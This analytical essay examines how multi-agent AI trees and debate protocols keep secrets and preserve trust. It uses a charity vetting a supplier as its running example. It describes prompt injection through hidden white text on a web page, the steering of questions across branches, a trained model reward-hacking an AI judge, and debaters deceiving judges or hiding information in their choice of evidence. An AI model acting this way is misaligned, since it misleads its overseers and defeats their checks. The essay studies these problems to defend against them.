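The remedy for each of the charity's two mishaps protects either integrity or confidentiality, but not both. If the charity finalizes the web leaf's question before any step has loaded the limit, the limit stays secret, but the white text still gets through if the leaf replies in prose.

If software instead accepts only a whole number from the leaf, the white text cannot reach the root. But to get a useful number, the root may send the leaf a thorough brief containing the limit, the complaints and the draft contract, and the leaf can type any sentence from that brief into the supplier's search box.

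Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a pattern that restricts replies in a similar way, called map-reduce after a method of distributed computing. In their example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to an accounting department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. Hidden instructions in a file can at most cause it to be counted as an invoice, which its author could have achieved by sending a real one. The pattern also forbids these isolated models to call arbitrary tools. This second restriction matters more for confidentiality, because limiting the reply to one bit doesn't protect a secret if the model can post it on the web.

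The step that combines the replies can be ordinary software if it uses an operation whose result one corrupted reply cannot change much. Suppose the charity has five separate leaves look up the going rate for the work on five websites. Four return £43,900, £44,000, £44,100 and £44,200, and the fifth, which has read a hostile page, returns £1. The average is about £35,240, but the median is still £44,000. This protection works only if fewer than half of the pages are hostile.

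### How one answer reaches another branch

The supplier can influence the accounts leaf through the root, although the table treats that leaf as safe because it reads only audited documents and exchanges messages only with the root. Suppose the web leaf reports that the supplier restructured in January 2025 and that earlier figures "describe a different business". The root finds this reasonable and asks the accounts leaf, "Was the supplier profitable in 2025?" The leaf correctly answers "yes". But the accounts also show heavy losses in each of the previous four years, which the root would have learned if it had asked about the past five years as planned.

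The accounts leaf has not read a word of the supplier's page, and nobody has told a lie. The supplier has chosen which true fact the root would learn. Giving the answer the same trust as the audited accounts would hide this, so its label has to take the question into account:

ω(answer) = min(ω(question), ω(documents)).

Under Biba's low-water-mark rule, a question from the root is only as trustworthy as the least trusted text the root read before writing it. After one untrusted answer, the root can therefore no longer ask anybody a trusted question. That answer's influence on the follow-up may be small. If the root picks the follow-up from a fixed list of eight questions, the supplier's page can control at most three bits of the choice, but if the root writes it freely, most of the wording may come from the page.

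Secrets can spread between branches by the same route. If the accounts leaf reports that the supplier is nearly insolvent and the root then asks the web leaf about "plans to avoid insolvency", the supplier's search log will contain a good clue to what is in the confidential accounts.

Existing systems work this way by design. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that creates several subagents to search the web in parallel. The lead agent reads their findings, decides whether it needs more research, and may then change its strategy or create more subagents. At the time of publication, the lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish, and the subagents could not coordinate. A hostile page read by one subagent therefore could not affect the others in its set, but it could affect the tasks of every subagent in the next set. Anthropic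 does not discuss this as a security matter, but it lists reduced "path dependency" among the benefits of separate subagents. That also benefits integrity, though only within each set.

Fokou's design for AI agents forbids child agents to communicate with their siblings "except through the orchestrator", the agent in charge, so one child's output can still reach another through it. Fokou also recognises that a compromised parent may write tasks that lead a child to do harm. The design relies on an independent checker to stop harmful actions, and Fokou tested it by sending 280 attacks straight to the point of execution, without involving a model. Those tests don't measure how often one child's answer changes another child's task.

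If the root writes every subquestion before reading any untrusted answer, the answers can't influence which steps the agent takes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this general approach plan-then-execute. It also removes much of the reason for having an intelligent root. Anthropic argues that a fixed sequence of steps can't handle research, because research is unpredictable and people doing it keep changing their approach as they make discoveries.

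A compromise is to ask in two rounds. The charity's root would send its five-year question to the accounts leaf before any leaf had replied, and would keep the answer with its trusted label. It could then ask any follow-ups, and the system would mark their answers as influenced by the supplier. The director would see that the accounts leaf had reported losses in the first round and a profit in the second. The supplier could still steer the second round, but it could not replace the first-round answer.

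### Sixteen short answers

A designer who wants to let the web leaf influence the root, but only a little, can count the messages that the leaf is able to send. Suppose the root receives no prose about the web page. It has a list of sixteen fixed questions, such as whether the page names an insurer, and software accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as a reply to each. The number of possible sets of replies is

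3¹⁶ = 43,046,721.

That is fewer than the 10⁸ messages among which Christiano expected to find no attack. A seventeenth question would raise the number to 129,140,163, which is more than 10⁸.

The count is correct only if it includes everything the supplier can vary. If the leaf can also fail to reply, and the root notices, each question has four outcomes, which gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. The software should therefore turn silence into "unclear" and deliver all replies after the same delay. Follow-up questions do not add to the total if the root chooses them by a fixed rule from the earlier replies, because the same replies then always lead to the same questions. Putting several suppliers in one context does increase the total. Three suppliers give 3⁴⁸, or about 8 × 10²², combinations, so the charity should use a separate root call for each supplier. Twin Agent's 100-character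 hints allow far more combinations than any of these totals.

Forty-three million cases are few enough to test completely. A person working at the rate Christiano assumed, 200,000 a year, would need about 215 years. But if the root is a language model that takes one second per case, a thousand copies running at once would finish in 12 hours. The charity could then check whether the set contains an attack instead of relying on Christiano's guess that it doesn't. *Universality and security amplification* also says that designers could probably strengthen the overseer against any attacks a search found. For example, the charity could change a question or the root's instructions and run the test again.

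Such a test can show that no combination of replies makes the root do something that a program can recognise as wrong, such as recommending a supplier that has no insurance or writing anything other than "accept" or "reject". The result holds only for the model version and surrounding text that were tested, so it no longer applies if the charity changes the £50,000 limit or adds a summary of the accounts. A model that chooses its words partly at random is harder to test. If some combination causes a failure in 1 percent of runs, a single run of that combination has a 99 percent chance of missing it.

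Testing cannot show that the replies are true. If a dishonest supplier obtains sixteen favourable answers, the root will recommend acceptance and still pass the test, because a supplier for which those answers were true would deserve to be accepted.

The charity also has to know what counts as a wrong recommendation. It can write down a few forbidden outcomes and check all 43 million cases against them. If it could write a rule that gave the right recommendation in every case, ordinary software could apply it, and the charity would not need a model at the root.

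### Where someone has to make an exception

Bell–LaPadula and Biba would block all four restricted messages in the table if strictly enforced, so somebody has to decide what to let through.

The step that compares the price with the limit, for example, reads an untrusted number and a secret one, so both the step and its result are secret and untrusted. The web leaf must not do the comparison, because that would expose the limit to it. A model at the root could do it, but the root would then be reading something the supplier wrote. It is best done by ordinary software that checks that the price is a number, compares the two figures and returns "within the limit" or "over the limit". The charity endorses that result because it understands the program and accepts that a supplier may properly influence the result by charging less. The supplier can also influence it by posting a false price, so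 a sensible charity would make its acceptance conditional on a binding quotation.

The complaints are harder. Suppose one alleges that the supplier abandoned a contract with a hospital, and a public register of contracts could confirm it. If the complaints leaf writes the search query, words from a private document go to a public website, and the complaint may contain a hidden instruction to include in it the names of the other people who complained. Having the root write the query does not solve this, because the root has by then read the leaf's answer and also knows the charity's secrets.

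The charity can avoid the problem by always searching the register for the supplier's name, whether or not anyone has complained, and passing all the entries to the complaints leaf. The query reveals that the charity is interested in the supplier, but it reveals nothing about the complaints because it is the same whatever they say. The leaf can receive all the entries because it is cleared for secrets and nobody trusts it. This takes more work than a targeted search, and it works only for checks that the charity thought of in advance.

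Even the final decision leaks a little information about the limit. A supplier that bids £51,000 and hears that its price was too high learns that the limit is below £51,000. If the charity answered any number of informal enquiries about price in the same way, a supplier that knew only that the limit was below £65,000 could find it to the nearest pound in sixteen enquiries, by halving the range each time. The charity has to declassify one bit, because it cannot keep its decision from the bidder, but it can refuse to answer repeated enquiries.

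Whoever makes these exceptions must not be influenced by the text that the rules are meant to control. Suppose the root may decide during the task what to tell the web leaf, and the supplier writes on its page that it can prepare an accurate quotation only for customers who state their maximum budget. If the root accepts this claim, it will release the limit to get an accurate quotation. This failure of integrity causes a failure of confidentiality, and a check on secrets would not prevent it if the root could waive the check. The charity should therefore set the exceptions before any step reads untrusted text, or leave them to a person. However, a director who reads the complaints in order to judge them can also be deceived by them.

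### Subagents that save context

Many AI products are now built like a reasoning tree, with an orchestrator that delegates parts of a task to subagents. Each subagent works in its own context and sends back a report. Developers seldom explain this separation as a boundary for secrets or for trust. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, recommends subagents for side jobs whose bulky output the main model won't need again, and lists preserving context as their first benefit. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* adds that everything left in a context slows the model's responses and raises the cost.

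For the research system, Anthropic's main argument was capacity. Several contexts hold more than one, and in its analysis of a test of web browsing, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. (The separation does not save tokens overall. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat.)

One performance argument for isolation comes closer to integrity. *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated office workers that handle dozens of tasks at once. The researchers observed that an agent working on a sales report and an engineering report in the same context may mix up the data or update the wrong spreadsheet. Their system moves complicated operations into subagents that return only structured results. No attacker is involved, but one task improperly influences the conclusion of another, which isolation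 for integrity is meant to prevent. At best, the system completed 15.2 percent of tasks, compared with 4.3 percent for the agents it was built on. Isolation was only one of several changes, and when the researchers removed components one by one, they found that learning from earlier successes had contributed most.

Isolation introduced for convenience can later provide security. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, give the example of processes, which operating systems use to keep each running program's memory separate. Designers introduced processes mainly so that programs could share one machine, and the same separation now prevents programs from reading each other's data. Pirch and colleagues found no comparable separation in the four agents they studied, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Every tool's output goes into the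 same context, so a hostile result can influence the next tool call directly, without a root passing it on. They propose giving each tool call a fresh context that holds only the data it needs, with explicit channels in and out.

Claude Code's subagents already have fresh contexts and explicit channels. What remains is to see what the channels let through. A subagent ordinarily does not see the main conversation or the files that the main model has read. It receives a task description that the main model writes freely, usually along with the project's standing instructions. Nothing in this arrangement prevents the main model from including a secret in the description. (One variety, called a fork, inherits the entire conversation.)

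On the way up, software scans each report before the main model reads it. If text in the report imitates the program's own system messages, the scan adds a character so that the main model reads it as ordinary text. The scan also puts a warning at the top of some suspicious reports, and the main model sees a header stating that instructions in a report carry no authority from the user. The scan never deletes or rewords anything, and Anthropic says that it does not judge whether content is malicious. In terms of the charity's tree, the answer has a trust label but no limit on its content, so a false statement that the supplier meets every requirement would pass unchanged. Any tool call that the report prompts must still pass the usual permission checks, so the product protects against harmful actions better than against false conclusions.

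Claude Code does isolate one thing, web fetching, for the sake of integrity. It fetches pages in a separate context window, which Anthropic says is to avoid the injection of malicious prompts.

Isolating steps to save space and isolating them for security lead to different choices about what to pass on. The £50,000 limit takes up only a few tokens, so leaving it out of a task description would save almost no space. Anthropic found that short, vague descriptions made its research subagents misunderstand their tasks or repeat one another's searches, so it now has the lead agent write detailed ones, which is good for the research but bad for secrecy. When a subagent summarises a long page for the main model, it keeps what seems important, and whoever wrote the white text will have tried to make "recommend this supplier" seem like the most important sentence on the page.

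## Where do the boundaries go in a debate?

The judge in a debate has to give a verdict that people can trust after reading arguments from debaters who may be lying. Suppose the charity has one AI system argue for accepting the supplier's bid and another argue for rejecting it, while a judge reads both sides and decides. Biba's strict policy would forbid the judge from reading either argument, and the low-water-mark policy would allow this but leave the verdict untrusted. Giving the honest debater a higher label would avoid the problem, but the charity needs the debate because it doesn't know which debater is honest.

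The comparisons with Biba and Clark–Wilson are again inferences.

### Debaters, quotations and judge under Clark–Wilson

Clark–Wilson suits a debate better because it admits untrusted data under certain conditions. Having two debaters resembles its separation of duty and improves on it in one respect, because a debater wins by exposing the opponent's error, while an officer who checks a clerk's invoice may gain nothing by finding a fraud. But as Anthropic noted in an autumn 2023 progress update, the debaters are usually one underlying system that researchers prompt to argue against itself, so neither may notice a false belief that both hold. A dishonest debater also needs no accomplice, since it only has to fool the judge.

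Checked quotations can serve as a verification procedure. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, describes a debate in which a debater can number a piece of text and cite it later, and the judge can trust that the citation reproduces the original. The charity could accept a quotation from the audited accounts only if software finds those exact words there. This would prevent a debater from inventing a loss, but not from quoting only the one bad year out of five. The check would also accept the white text, because it really is on the supplier's page. The debater who favours the bid could quote it, and a judge that is a language model might obey it.

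The judge would be the transformation procedure, and rule C5 would require a valid verdict on every possible transcript. "Valid" is only a useful standard here if it means "correct", and nobody can easily check whether a verdict is correct when the question needed a debate. Testing every input is also impossible, because an argument of 250 arbitrary lowercase letters can carry about 1,175 bits, far more than Christiano's 27.

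Barnes and colleagues set a weaker condition. If h is a completely honest debater and s is any dishonest strategy, they require

P(the judge prefers h to s) > 1/2 for every s.

This condition covers only debates in which one side is honest. They argue that what the judge does when both debaters lie does not matter, because it does not change which strategy is best. A success rate just above half is enough to make honesty the better strategy during training, but a charity that relies on a single verdict needs a much better judge.

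### Narrowing the dispute to one claim

Barnes and colleagues began with free-form debates. They found that a dishonest debater could ignore questions, pretend to misunderstand them, and steer the discussion away from the weak part of its argument. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not decide reliably.

They therefore introduced recursive rules. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims. The argument, including the claim it supports, can be up to 250 characters long. Each debater then has another 250 characters to object to the other's argument, and the opponent concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. To be cautious, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

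In one worked example, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The next round narrows the dispute to whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and the round after that to whether there are two or one between 5 and 10, which the judge can settle by counting.

The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes. The questions came from a book of short, confusing physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The researchers were still finding easy ways to make the debates fail.

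The recursion narrows the question to the last round, but the judge still receives the text of all the earlier rounds. The two debaters together can write up to 1,000 characters per round, so after five rounds the judge may have 5,000 characters to read, four-fifths of them from rounds it is not judging. Barnes and colleagues ask the judge to focus mostly on the final round, but an unreasonably compelling argument from the first round can still affect the verdict, and so can the white text if a debater quoted it in that round.

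The judge sees the earlier rounds because the final claims may be unintelligible without them. Barnes and colleagues observe that a small piece of an argument tends to become ambiguous when it is cut out. A designer could show the judge only the last round and a list of definitions, but the debaters would have to write the definitions, and a dishonest debater would choose ones that favored its own side.

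The judge also accepts as true anything both debaters agree on, assuming that at least one of them is honest. If both make the same mistake, it therefore reaches the verdict unchallenged.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Even the question about primes between 5 and 10 is ambiguous. If "between" includes 5, there are two such primes, 5 and 7, and the dishonest debater is right. But 5 is also one of the primes up to 5, so adding the two groups counts it twice. If "between" excludes 5, the groups don't overlap, but the second contains only one prime, 7. The dishonest debater wants to use whichever meaning suits the step being challenged.

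Suppose the debater who favours the bid argues that the supplier is profitable, and that a profitable supplier will not collapse during the contract. The accounts show a profit in 2025 after four years of heavy losses. When challenged on the first step, the debater uses "profitable" to mean in 2025, but when challenged on the second, uses it to mean over five years. Barnes and colleagues found that an honest debater's explanations of this trick did not work reliably within a tight character limit. In one of their physics debates, "the iceberg" sometimes meant the ice together with the air trapped inside it and sometimes only the ice.

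The proposed remedy is cross-examination. A debater may pick an earlier statement and question a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that statement, with no access to anything that happened later. The question and the answer are each limited to 200 characters. The debater can ask perhaps ten such copies, which cannot communicate with each other, and then show the judge whichever answer it likes.

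In the charity's debate, the honest debater asks what period "profitable" covers. If the copies consistently answer "2025", the honest debater attacks the second step, because one good year does not show that the supplier will survive. If they consistently answer "five years", it uses the accounts to attack the first step. If they disagree, it shows the judge the contradiction. If each copy chose between the two meanings at random, ten answers would all agree only once in 512 attempts. A dishonest debater can also refuse to answer clearly, and Barnes and colleagues only hope that the judge will hold this against that debater.

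The isolation here is a form of secrecy that protects the integrity of the verdict. It hides the later rounds from the earlier copy and each copy's answers from the others. The later rounds could be made public without harm, as long as the copy answering the question had not read them.

The question itself can break the secrecy. "Does 'profitable' cover five years, as your second step needs?" reveals to the copy which step is being challenged, and all ten copies could follow the same rule of giving the most convenient answer to such questions. As with the charity's questions to the web leaf, neutral wording such as "What period does 'profitable' cover?" reveals less.

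Barnes and colleagues also worried that training with cross-examination could produce strange behaviour, because the game may have no stable solution. Cross-examination rewards a debater for coordinating with its own copies while staying unpredictable to an opponent, which may be a copy of the same model. They compare this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, in which partners must make the same move but have no private way of agreeing on it. Human debaters cannot be copied, so their experiments needed substitutes, such as returning to an earlier round and replaying the debate after the debater had committed to an answer.

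### From PSPACE to NEXP

Questioning separate copies resembles a multi-prover proof, in which a verifier with limited time questions several powerful provers who cannot communicate. Classic results in complexity theory show that a verifier with one prover can settle the problems in a class called PSPACE, while a verifier with two isolated provers can settle those in NEXP, which is believed to be a larger class.

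PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate with a fast judge can solve every problem in PSPACE. It cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out the best moves by searching through every possible debate while storing only about one transcript at a time.

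NEXP contains problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check. The proof can be exponentially long, so each extra character in the question may double the proof's length. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE, and most theorists believe it includes more, although nobody has proved this.

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. In a dispute over a computation with 2ⁿ steps, the dishonest debater claims a false final result and states what the computer's memory contained at the start, at the halfway point and at the end. At least one half must contain a mistake, so the honest debater challenges that half. Each round halves the disputed part, so a computation of about a million steps takes 20 rounds to reduce to one step, which the judge can check.

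This works if the judge can read the entire memory. If the memory is longer than the debate, the debaters can only describe it vaguely, and the dishonest debater can change what its description means after each challenge. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy from the start of the debate for a single bit of the memory at any moment. The copy has no information about which half is in dispute, so its answers act as a commitment to one complete version of the computation, although nobody writes that version out. The honest debater can then find the mistake in it.

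The theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that each knows everything the other knows. Real debaters have neither advantage.

### Hiding a text from the judge

In some experiments, researchers withhold a document from the judge so that the judge knows less than the debaters, as a human overseer would when supervising a more capable AI. They aren't trying to keep the document secret or protect the judge from its text. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. Both debaters read a passage from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and argue for opposing answers, while the judge sees only the debate. The debaters may tell the judge whatever they like about the passage.

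*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment of this kind in which debate led to better judgments than consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer. But the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Part of the benefit may therefore come from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from the judge checking arguments better.

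Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything. One model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally, and made no significant difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked the solution much less often when they had a critic's opinion. In Clark and Wilson's terms, they accepted untrusted data without validating it. This pattern comes from only five pairings, which are too few to establish a rule.

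Carro and colleagues also hid no text, relying instead on a real difference in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and the judges were either laypeople or weaker models. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each judge chose between two statements before and after reading. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy did not improve it. Many of these people started with a false belief about the topic, so the gain is real progress, but the result is barely better than guessing and far below the 90 percent that Barnes and colleagues wanted. Among the AI judges, without any induced prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

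### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes its story, but it does not help when the debater does not know where its argument goes wrong. Barnes and colleagues met this problem when Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was confident that it did, because otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue for a difference. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but could not say which step had failed.

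Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. At least one of these assertions is false, but the honest debater can only guess which. If 20 successive two-way splits lead to a single false assertion, random guessing finds it in about one in a million debates.

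The proposed solution, prover–estimator debate, changes the opponent's task. A prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The opponent, an estimator named Bob, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true and does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction, and the reward increases with the size of Bob's error.

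Suppose one of the ten subclaims behind Alice's claim is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. If Alice challenges one of these estimates, she will probably pick a true subclaim, so Bob will be only 10 percentage points off. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, he will be about 1 point off. She therefore gains little by attacking his estimates, and Bob can safely give her original claim a low probability.

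The drawback is that Bob can defeat some correct arguments in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do is stable with ρ = 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100, so a 1 percent doubt about each step could overturn it completely. The protocol rejects such an argument even when it is correct, because it cannot tell it from an obfuscated one. (An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. A revision of July 2026 contains the repaired version.)

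The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions. Bob may also need much more computation than Alice if she makes many subclaims at once. For ten subclaims, the bound on his computation contains a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion, so each step has to split a claim into only a few subclaims.

Prover–estimator debate also contains a small isolated step. At the end, a fresh call to the prover, made "with no other debate context", supplies the evidence that the human will judge. The prover cannot adapt the evidence to the dispute because the dispute is not in its context. This isolation serves the same purpose as questioning an earlier copy.

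*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with a simpler choice. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, and the majority decides. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 do not really support it, so a random pick has at least a one in four chance of finding one. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single false one is enough to change the result, so Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

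Bob never needs to know where the flaw is. With a one in four chance at each of five levels, he has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim in each debate, so about 3,100 debates would catch it with 95 percent probability. Checking every paper at every level would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on each individual question, which is a stronger guarantee than prover–estimator debate gives. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same arguments if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

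The human in their protocol sees only the last subclaim, so isolation is tighter than under the rules of Barnes and colleagues. But the proof assumes that each subclaim is a question with a definite answer and that the human answers it correctly. Real subclaims in plain English would bring back the ambiguity that made the earlier rounds necessary.

Researchers have barely begun to train models on these protocols. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as provers and estimators on reading-comprehension questions. The estimators did not reliably learn to give accurate probabilities, and the provers often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. The experiment did not test obfuscated arguments, and the models were too weak for the failure to be much evidence about more capable ones.

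Training on simpler debates has worked better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gains in judges' accuracy from such training; an earlier attempt had found no significant increase. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers first trained a single model on mathematics problems with rewards from an AI judge. Its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and fell, because it had learned to get high rewards from the judge without solving the problems correctly. Training two models to debate reduced this problem.

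### What a correct verdict can give away

A debate can reach the right verdict and still reveal a secret. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win with any of several correct arguments, and may choose among them to convey something else. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. They show with a mathematical model that slight biases in this choice can pass on information over many rounds while the debater still wins. Their proposed check for persistent bias limits this strategy but does not make the transcript confidential.

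Even without a hidden strategy, the charity's debaters could reveal its £50,000 limit to anyone who read the transcript, simply by arguing honestly about whether the price was within it. To protect the limit, the charity would have to keep it out of the debate or control who reads the transcript. The table shows which parties each aim would keep apart, as inferred from these designs.

| Parties | Does confidentiality separate them? | Does integrity separate them? |
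|---|---|---|
| The judge and a secret source | Yes, if the judge or a reader of the transcript may not know its contents | No, because the judge needs evidence from it |
| The judge and earlier rounds | Only if those rounds contain secrets | Yes, although the 2019 rules leave them visible |
| The two debaters | Only if one holds data that the other may not see | Yes, while both write their arguments for a round |
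| Copies of one debater | No, because all of them may know the same things | Yes, so that they cannot agree on a story |
| An earlier copy and the later rounds | No, because the later rounds may be public | Yes, so that the copy cannot fit its answer to the attack |
| The prover's final call and the preceding debate | No | Yes, so that the prover cannot fit its evidence to the dispute |
| The judge and the passage in hidden-text experiments | No | No, because the separation only imitates a weaker overseer |
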